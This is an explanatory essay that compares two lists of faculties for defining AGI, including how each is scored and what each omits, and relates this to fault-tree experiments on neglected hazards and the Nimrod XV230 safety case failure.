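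Nobody could have carried out the whole procedure when Burnell and colleagues proposed it, and they reported no scores for any model. Good tests existed for problem solving and some kinds of perception, but there were large gaps elsewhere. Alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

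The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge that a system with web access could pass a test of historical memory by looking up the answers, and say that human participants should then at least have the same tools. A product that keeps notes between conversations might therefore do well on their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues might treat the notes as a workaround.

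### What each list leaves out

The table matches each DeepMind faculty with its nearest equivalent in *A Definition of AGI*.

| DeepMind faculty | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Perception | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | Writing, image generation and voice, but no control of a body |
| Attention | No separate component; some reasoning and speed tasks need it |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage, and induction within reasoning |
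| Memory | General knowledge and all three memory components |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | None; avoiding invented facts comes closest |
| Executive functions | Planning and adaptation, worth 1% each |
| Problem solving | Mathematics, in part |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind (working out what others believe), worth 2%, and parts of other components |
| None | Speed |

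Some of these differences are only about how to divide faculties into components, but when the components have equal weights, the division affects the total. Merging the three memory components into one would give GPT-5 27% on the new component, the average of 40%, 0% and 40%, and raise its total, now averaged over eight components, from 57% to 65%. Merging knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics instead, where GPT-5 is strongest, would lower its total to 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many.

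The lists also differ in what they include. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed, but they leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They include control of a body or a robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They also include the ability to forget outdated information, which has no entry in the other list.

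Each list is incomplete by the other's standard. If weak metacognition rules out human-level generality, a system could earn all the points in *A Definition of AGI* and still fall short, unless the listed tasks happen to require metacognition. If speed is essential, a system could have an excellent DeepMind profile and still be too slow to qualify.

Even if the two lists had agreed, that would not have shown they were complete, because both groups started from human psychology and could have missed the same things. The 2012 list of competency areas included motivation and emotion, which neither newer list treats as main items. Burnell and colleagues present their taxonomy as a starting point. They expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it, and note that some systems can already perceive with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

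### Necessary for AGI, or enough for it

A faculty is necessary if no system without it is an AGI. Ten faculties are jointly sufficient if every system that has all ten is an AGI. A coverage argument needs joint sufficiency, which is the completeness premise applied to faculties. If the faculties are only known to be necessary, we can infer only that a system missing one of them is not yet an AGI.

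Hendrycks and colleagues commit themselves to both claims. If a score of 100% signifies AGI, the ten components are sufficient, and since a system that lacks one cannot reach 100%, each is also necessary. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they say that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive and that their knowledge tests cover only some subjects. They offer the score as a measure of a broader idea, the versatility of an educated adult. A system might score 100% and still lack something that such adults have, so the definition could be wrong even though people may define a word as they like.

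Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But they only hypothesise that the ten capture the key capabilities a general system needs. Even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

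General intelligence may not require every faculty on the lists. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind adult most of those for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that either lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every sense.

Another problem is that most people would fail their test of human generality. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". By definition, half of all people are below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores on mental tests tend to rise together, so the true share is larger, but it would still be only 1 in 11 if the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of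 0.5.

### How factor analysis finds abilities

CHC theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method that infers abilities from the way people's test scores vary together. Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, reading, mental rotation and map-reading. If people who score high on vocabulary also tend to score high on reading, and the same is true of mental rotation and map-reading, two underlying abilities, one verbal and one spatial, might explain the pattern.

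In the simplest version, with a single ability, a person's score on test *j* is

z_j = λ_j F + e_j

Here z_j is the score on a standard scale, F is the person's level of the ability, and e_j is the part of the score specific to that test. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the test reflects the ability. If the specific parts are independent of F and of one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56. The statistician infers the loadings and the number of abilities needed from the observed correlations.

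This method can miss an ability that everyone has. The covariance of two tests, from which their correlation is calculated, is the average over all the people of

(x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y)

If everyone scores 20 out of 20 on the first test, x always equals its mean, so the first bracket is always zero and the covariance with every other test is zero too. No factor can appear for the ability being tested, even if people use it all day.

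In practice, few abilities are so uniform across people. Almost every healthy adult can remember yesterday's conversation, but some remember much more of it than others, and a hard enough test reveals the difference. This is how long-term memory storage, the most serious gap in GPT-5's profile, got onto a list derived from factor analysis. Such a list is more likely to omit abilities that are so easy for people that psychologists had no reason to write a hard test.

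Hendrycks and colleagues cover some of these abilities anyway. They include questions that almost any adult could answer, such as the one about the glass bottle, and they grade a machine against a standard rather than by its rank among test-takers, so it can lose points for lacking an ability everyone has. But they had to choose those questions by judgment, because they could not use a century of factor analysis to decide which universal abilities to include.

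The DeepMind list draws on wider evidence, which helps to identify abilities that another list might miss. Studies of brain damage, for instance, can show what happens when a person loses an ability that healthy people share. The DeepMind taxonomy has entries for detecting motion and for turning attention to a sudden change, and *A Definition of AGI* has no separate entry for either. Even so, somebody has to think of an ability before testing for it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in 2026 that he would be surprised if OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can, but he did not name anything it could not do.

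Human test results also support inferences that machine results may not. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. An examiner can therefore use a short set of tests to infer something about abilities the tests leave out. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI capabilities also improve together as the computing power used in training increases. But GPT-5's uneven scores suggest that testers cannot rely on the human pattern when deciding what to leave untested.

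### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine components and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they give almost the same example. They write that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend that testers report all ten scores as well as the total.

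Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to s_n. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. The next table shows three of these averages for a system with nine perfect scores and one weak one.

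| Weakest score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Fourati's coherence score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. Averaging this way lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, the total Fourati uses for it, to 24%.

The coherence score makes a serious gap hard to overlook, but it is extremely sensitive near zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from collapsing, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of the strictly correct 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for long-term memory storage, an improvement few users would notice, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a percentage point and its coherence score from 24% to about 36%.

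Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match.

Averages also hide gaps within a component. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing, all of them for speech recognition and voice quality. It earned none for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music. A DeepMind profile would hide gaps in the same way if testers averaged the tasks within each faculty, which Burnell and colleagues describe as the simplest of several methods.

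### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, raised a more basic objection to lists of tasks in 2019, arguing that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Suppose one system needed a million examples to master each task on a list and another needed ten. Both would score 100%, although the second would be far better at learning something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

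Both lists include learning, which partly answers this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can store new information and work out unfamiliar rules, and they count the abstract reasoning in Chollet's tests as part of on-the-spot reasoning. But these abilities make up so little of their total that a system with no long-term memory storage, no induction (finding the principle behind examples) and no adaptation to unstated rules could still score 85%. The DeepMind profile has a separate line for learning, so the same system would show an obvious weakness there.

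Burnell and colleagues also criticize earlier measures, including Chollet's, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition. A test of learning may measure that faculty well but provide little evidence about the others on the list.

Private questions do not fully answer Chollet either. They stop a system from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar problems. The third version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, is designed to measure learning more directly, using small games without instructions in which a player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level.

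In March 2026, AI Fire reported that the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. In the same setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

Chollet's objection is therefore still a good reason to distrust a total score, but it no longer shows that the best models learn new tasks of this kind less efficiently than people do. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks.

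Astra's result also depended on the software that connected it to the games. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It reached 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. How well a model learns can depend heavily on the memory its developers give it, which supports DeepMind's proposal to test whole systems.

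### Scores for the models of 2026

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, dated September 2026) used eight of GPT-5's ten scores, all but those for vision and hearing, to represent the most capable AI. Those scores were almost a year old by then, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that at least the reasoning score was out of date.

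Some people treat the total score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took GPT-5's score to suggest that AI was already halfway there, and they expected the rest to need mostly ordinary research and engineering. In a later comment on the article, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, repeated his forecast of a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95% with only half the points for long-term memory storage, so the forecast could come true while a serious bottleneck remained.

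Neither list settled the argument when public claims of AGI came. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that he had given no definition or test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, answered Huang with a different list, ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They count success on any eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objected that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

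## The car that would not start: experiments on incomplete lists of faults

Nobody has proved either list of ten faculties complete, so readers have to judge how much each one leaves out. A reviewer who signs off a list of hazards makes the same kind of judgment. In the 1970s, three psychologists tested how well people judge what is missing, using incomplete lists of reasons a car might not start.

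*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that both students and experienced garage mechanics took far too little account of what was missing from a list of reasons a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) presented these results alongside other evidence on how people judge risk.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, which may have causes of their own. Engineers use such trees to estimate risks in systems too new to have an accident record. One tree shows how radioactive material could escape from waste buried in a salt deposit. If an engineer leaves out a branch, the calculated risk won't include any accident that would start there.

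### Seven branches, then four

The full tree for the car had six named branches: battery charge, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". In the student experiment, 93 people saw this tree and two other groups saw pruned versions. One group of 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the other, of 26, saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

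Everyone estimated how many of every 100 trips that begin at least a minute late because the car will not start are due to each branch. The tree had a branch for everything else because, as the instructions warned, the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Cars fail for the same reasons whichever diagram people look at, so the percentage for a missing branch should be added to "all other problems". Students with the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5% of delays, the ignition for 14.4%, mischief for 5.1% and all other problems for 7.8%. Students with the first pruned tree should therefore have given "all other problems" the sum of these, 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0%.

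As a second comparison, the table gives the share that "all other problems" would have received if people had completely forgotten the missing branches and divided the delays among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before. For the first pruned tree, this share is 7.8 divided by 61.1, or 12.8%.

| Share given to "all other problems" | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
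|---|---|---|---|
| By people with the full tree | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| If people forgot the missing branches | 12.8% | 16.7% | 9.7% |
| By people with the pruned tree | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| If people allowed fully for the missing branches | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree, which left out starters, ignition systems and vandals, answered almost as if those causes did not exist. The share of failures they attributed to the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly as it would if they had completely forgotten the missing causes.

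The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. They gave "all other problems" more than twice the share it would have received if they had forgotten the omitted faults, but less than half the share it should have received. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the comparison with students is rough.

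In a second study, the team replicated the result and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start at all. People who had seen a pruned tree thought this was less likely. This matters more for safety than how people divided failures among the branches, because an incomplete list of faults can make the failure itself seem rarer.

The effect could also put people who list hazards thoroughly at a disadvantage. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by going through all the improbable ways it could escape. The audience may never have thought of most of them and may leave more worried. If so, a company that publishes a list of forty hazards could look more dangerous than a competitor that lists ten.

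### Two groups that cannot both be right

The 46.8% figure comes from other students' estimates, which nobody checked against repair records. The full tree may have distorted those estimates. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when the team presented it as two branches instead of one. Students with the full tree may therefore have overestimated how many failures starting and ignition problems cause, simply because each had its own branch.

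Comparing the two pruned groups' estimates reveals a large error, even without the full tree as a standard. One group attributed 85.7% of delays to the battery, fuel and engine branches, and the other attributed 77.3% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. These are different causes, so their true shares cannot add up to more than 100%, but the estimates add up to 163%. At least one group must have greatly overestimated the share of delays caused by the branches it could see.

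This conclusion may be too strong, because a student who had no branch for the starting system might have counted a broken starter motor as a battery problem. Some of the excess would then come from sorting the same failures differently rather than from forgetting starter motors.

### Why the missing causes drop out

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call ambiguity, against two others, availability and credibility. Availability is the tendency to judge things as common when examples come easily to mind. The label "ignition" reminds people of ignition faults, but "all other problems" reminds them of very little. Under the credibility explanation, people may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the main causes, so they sensibly infer that "all other problems" has a small share.

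To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed which causes people could think of and, separately, how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse when the tree's designer could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

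The original instructions contained a warning, but it did not prevent the error. This suggests that the cause was not too much trust in the person who drew the tree, which a warning might have corrected. A note at the top of a hazard list saying that the list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, fit the car experiment into a general account of probability judgments. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

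P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Listing the possibilities that a description contains usually increases its support. "All other problems" therefore has less support than the same problems would have if the tree named them.

A rough calculation with this formula puts the three groups on one scale. Take each branch's percentage on the full tree as its support, and let *w* be the fraction of that support that the missing causes keep once they are hidden inside "all other problems". On the first pruned tree, the missing branches had 39.0% between them and everything else had 61.1%, so the students' answer of 14.0% gives

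(7.8 + 39.0*w*) / (61.1 + 39.0*w*) = 0.14

The solution is *w* ≈ 0.02, meaning the missing causes kept about 2% of their weight. The same calculation gives about 7% for students with the second pruned tree and 24% for the mechanics. People who allowed fully for the missing branches would score 100%.

Tversky and Koehler also found that people's estimates for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and more so when they judge probabilities than frequencies. In the car task, people estimated frequencies, as numbers of delays out of 100. Safety engineers often state risks as probabilities, which may make the problem worse.

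*Memory and Probability*, a newer paper by Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, models such errors as a result of how memory works. A question brings similar experiences to mind, and those experiences make others harder to recall. The model explains why people overestimate unlikely events that a question mentions and neglect events it does not mention, and the team's own experiments supported its predictions. Applied to the car, it suggests that the visible branches contribute to people's neglect of the missing ones. Reading "battery" makes people think of flat batteries, which makes it harder to think of a faulty starter. A safety reviewer might therefore find more gaps by writing their own list of hazards before reading the official one, though the car experiments did not test this.

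### Thinking up more causes

An obvious remedy is to have people think of more causes before making their estimates. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tried this in a 1988 study that extended the research on pruned trees to managers.

The later paper *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) shows that listing more reasons can backfire. In one experiment, people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. Someone who struggles to add a tenth hazard to a list may likewise conclude that the list is complete.

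In two further experiments, this depended on how much people knew about the subject. Those who knew little relied on how easy recall felt, while those who knew more relied on what they recalled. The remedy should therefore be safer with experts, who treat each additional cause as evidence that the list has gaps. Ofir also found that knowledge reduced the original bias. People who knew more were more accurate with a pruned tree, but they still did not allow fully for the missing branches.

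The car experiments suggest an easier remedy. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, and people who saw only a branch's name could accurately estimate how troublesome it would look with its details filled in. Fischhoff and colleagues had found that students and mechanics neglected whole branches when these were left off the tree, so a bare heading may restore most of the weight that a missing branch loses. A safety team that has not had time to study, say, sabotage by employees could at least list it as a hazard and mark it as unexamined.

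This works only for hazards that somebody can name. It also gives whoever writes the headings some influence over the answer, since people give more weight to hazards listed under two headings than under one.

### From car trouble to hazard reviews

The people in these experiments were asked to estimate shares of failures, not to search the tree for missing branches. A safety reviewer's job is to do that search, usually with more time and with colleagues to consult. Safety engineers also have formal methods for identifying hazards that prompt them to consider each part or function of a system in turn, so they need not rely on whatever comes to mind. The mechanics' figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a professional review misses.

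The car task was also easier than a hazard review because the missing causes were ordinary faults that the mechanics had spent years repairing. A reviewer of a new kind of aircraft or AI system may never have encountered the missing hazard, and so could not recall it. The experiments show that people neglect causes they already know about, but do not measure how well people allow for causes that nobody knows about.

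Slovic and colleagues use accidents as evidence from real systems. They list six ways experts overlook routes to disaster, such as ignoring human error or failing to see how a system works as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. Engineers who had checked each cooling system separately might have found nothing wrong. Such cases prove that experts miss things, but the team picked them because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often this happens.

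A related problem is how far to trust experts who say they are sure a list is complete. In the earlier calculation of the risk from an incomplete list, raising the engineers' confidence from 95% to 99% cut the total risk by nearly three-quarters. That reduction is justified only if people who are 99% sure are right about 99% of the time. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how confident they were. When they put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time.

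Experts can be overconfident too. In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, all seven would miss in only one of 128 such studies. But the engineers were all judging the same embankment and may have shared a mistaken assumption.

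Both studies give reason to ask for a track record before accepting a figure such as 99%, though neither was about the completeness of a list. A safety team could record how often a new hazard turned up after it had declared a list complete. If that had happened with 3 of its last 20 lists, 99% confidence in the next one would be hard to defend.

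## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the main danger

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, engineers and officials had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, including a log of hazards, and had accepted that the aircraft was safe.

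Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers the aircraft's design and maintenance as well as the safety case, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

The lost aircraft, XV230, had entered service in 1969. At about that time its manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could restart an engine they had shut down in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a "dry bay", a compartment that sat beside a fuel tank but was not meant to hold fuel itself.

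Haddon-Cave's summary of his findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes two later changes that made the arrangement more dangerous. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to the duct, which kept the duct hot for much of the flight. In about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which created a new way for fuel to escape.

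Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct or its attachments ignited the fuel, but could only rank the possible sources of the fuel by probability. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, followed by a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes in the dry bay.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes fuel overflowing from a tank through a blow-off valve in front of the dry bay, running back along the outside of the fuselage and re-entering through joints and seals. If this is what happened, the valve and the duct were both working as designed.

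### Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did the first two phases of the safety case. A Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did the third, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had no part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that few of them knew it existed.

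The fatal hazard was on the list as entry H73 in the hazard log, which concerned a catastrophic fire involving the duct and the air-conditioning system attached to it. BAE Systems did not assess it properly and left it "Open" (work on it was unfinished) and "Unclassified" (it had no risk rating). Haddon-Cave found that the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. For many of these it recommended only further work.

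At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team failed to read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated the open hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

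In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its own procedures.

The item premise was therefore false for H73, a listed hazard that nobody had dealt with. An auditor who checked in 2006 that every entry had a rating could have passed H73, which had one by then.

The safety case also made false, reassuring statements about the duct and the fuel system. The table compares four of them with the Military Aviation Authority's account.

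| Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither detection nor suppression |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when engines were starting | The air conditioning used it routinely throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
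| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and, on operational aircraft, once a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak rate was wrong by a wide margin. If the figure applied to each coupling separately and an aircraft had 500 couplings, one aircraft would have had a leak about every 2,000 flying hours. At that rate, about six Nimrods would have had to be flying day and night for the fleet to have a leak every fortnight.

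Finding these errors did not require advanced analysis. A mechanic could have looked in the bay for a fire extinguisher, and a flight engineer would have known when the duct was hot.

The completeness premise also failed, at the level of accident sequences. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) defines a hazard log as a record of hazards, accident sequences and accidents. The hazard "Fire at the cross-feed duct" covers the accident wherever the fuel came from, but the safety case did not identify the most likely accident sequence, in which fuel overflowed from the valve and ran back into the bay. RAF personnel already knew from experience that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. An estimate of the fire risk based only on leaking couplings would have been too low even with the right leak rate.

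A good response to H73 might have made this omission harmless. If crews had stopped using the duct in flight, for example, there would have been no hot pipe to ignite the fuel, wherever it came from. Addressing a broad entry can protect against causes nobody has listed, provided the remedy doesn't depend on the cause.

### Four ways to look for hazards

A Ministry of Defence procedure on early hazard identification suggests using checklists, the logs of earlier projects and the accident history of similar systems. These sources help engineers find hazards that somebody has met before. For new combinations of equipment, engineers use formal methods, four of which are described in the table.

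| Method | What the engineers do | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | List the ways each component can fail and trace the effects | Accidents in which every component works as designed |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of a process | Anything missing from the drawings |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Map what controls what, then ask when each control action would be unsafe | Physical effects that do not appear on the map |
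| Zonal hazard analysis | Examine everything installed in the same part of the aircraft | Causes that start in another zone |

Engineers doing an FMEA of the Nimrod's blow-off valve would consider what happens if the valve sticks open or shut, but they might not consider where the fuel goes when the valve opens correctly. The guide words in HAZOP, a method chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, are better at prompting that question. Applying "more flow" to refuelling leads a team to consider a full tank and an open valve. But a team working from a diagram of the fuel system might stop where the fuel leaves the aircraft, because the diagram probably wouldn't show the outside of the fuselage.

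Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and diagram the people and devices that control the system. For each control action, they then consider four possibilities: it might be unsafe to omit the action, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Pumping fuel into a tank that is already full is an action continued too long, so STPA could have identified the overflow without assuming that any component had failed. The engineers would still have had to work out that the fuel could reach the duct.

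The Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* explains why engineers also study each physical space. A system may have a fairly low risk by itself but create a new hazard when installed beside another. The combination premise fails in such cases, and the dry bay is an obvious example. A narrow zonal analysis would have found the duct and the couplings there but missed the blow-off valve, which was in the next zone forward.

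These blind spots differ, so using two methods should reveal more risks than using one. Henry Potts and colleagues tested this in a 2014 study at a British clinic for patients taking drugs to prevent blood clots. On the same day, they ran one workshop using a version of FMEA adapted for health care and another using a structured form of "what if?" questions. The first workshop identified 72 risks and the second 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. Both lists also had little overlap with the risks that staff had described in interviews or that the clinic had found by investigating earlier incidents.

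A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many risks both workshops missed. If two searches are independent and every risk is equally easy to find, the total number of risks is about the product of the two counts divided by the number found by both. At most 30 risks can have been on both lists, so the estimated total is at least 72 × 61 / 30, or about 146. With 30 in common, the workshops found 103 different risks between them and missed about 43. Neither assumption is quite true. Some risks are obvious to everybody, which lowers the estimate, and the two methods direct attention to different things, which raises it.

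Other comparisons have found more agreement. When Sardar Muneeb Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars, the two methods gave similar results. The clinic's figures may therefore reflect the people involved and the scope of the workshop as much as the methods. Even so, they make it hard to accept that a hazard list is complete just because one team followed one recognised method.

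Safety engineers disagree about whether they can show that a hazard analysis is complete. In a 2016 exchange on a mailing list, one engineer wrote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically and that the profession requires only best efforts. Another thought it possible in theory, but only with a complete and accurate model of causes. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) replied that techniques exist for ensuring completeness at least some of the time. He compared the doubts to older scepticism about formal methods, which companies now use routinely to show that critical software is free of run-time errors. Ladkin is right that a partial guarantee is worth having, but such a guarantee applies only to the model, and the Nimrod engineers' model wrongly assumed that the duct was cold during flight.

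### Leveson's criticism and the defenders' answer

Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Engineers asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so, and she would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe. She also objects that engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much, and that the work can become mere paperwork.

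The Nimrod case fits this description closely. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those responsible for the safety case thought they were recording something they already knew. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft only in 2002, long after the Nimrod was designed, but the Nimrod's safety case could still have led to modifications.

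Conlin, Brabazon and Lee had noticed the same tendency before the accident. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (2003), they complained that many safety reports in hazardous industries "strive to present a favourable picture". They were less convinced by a company's claim to have a procedure for every hazard than by a reasoned explanation of why its way of managing safety suited its work.

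Defenders of safety cases draw the opposite lesson from the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) takes this to support the view that safety cases are crucial when people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave still called them "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

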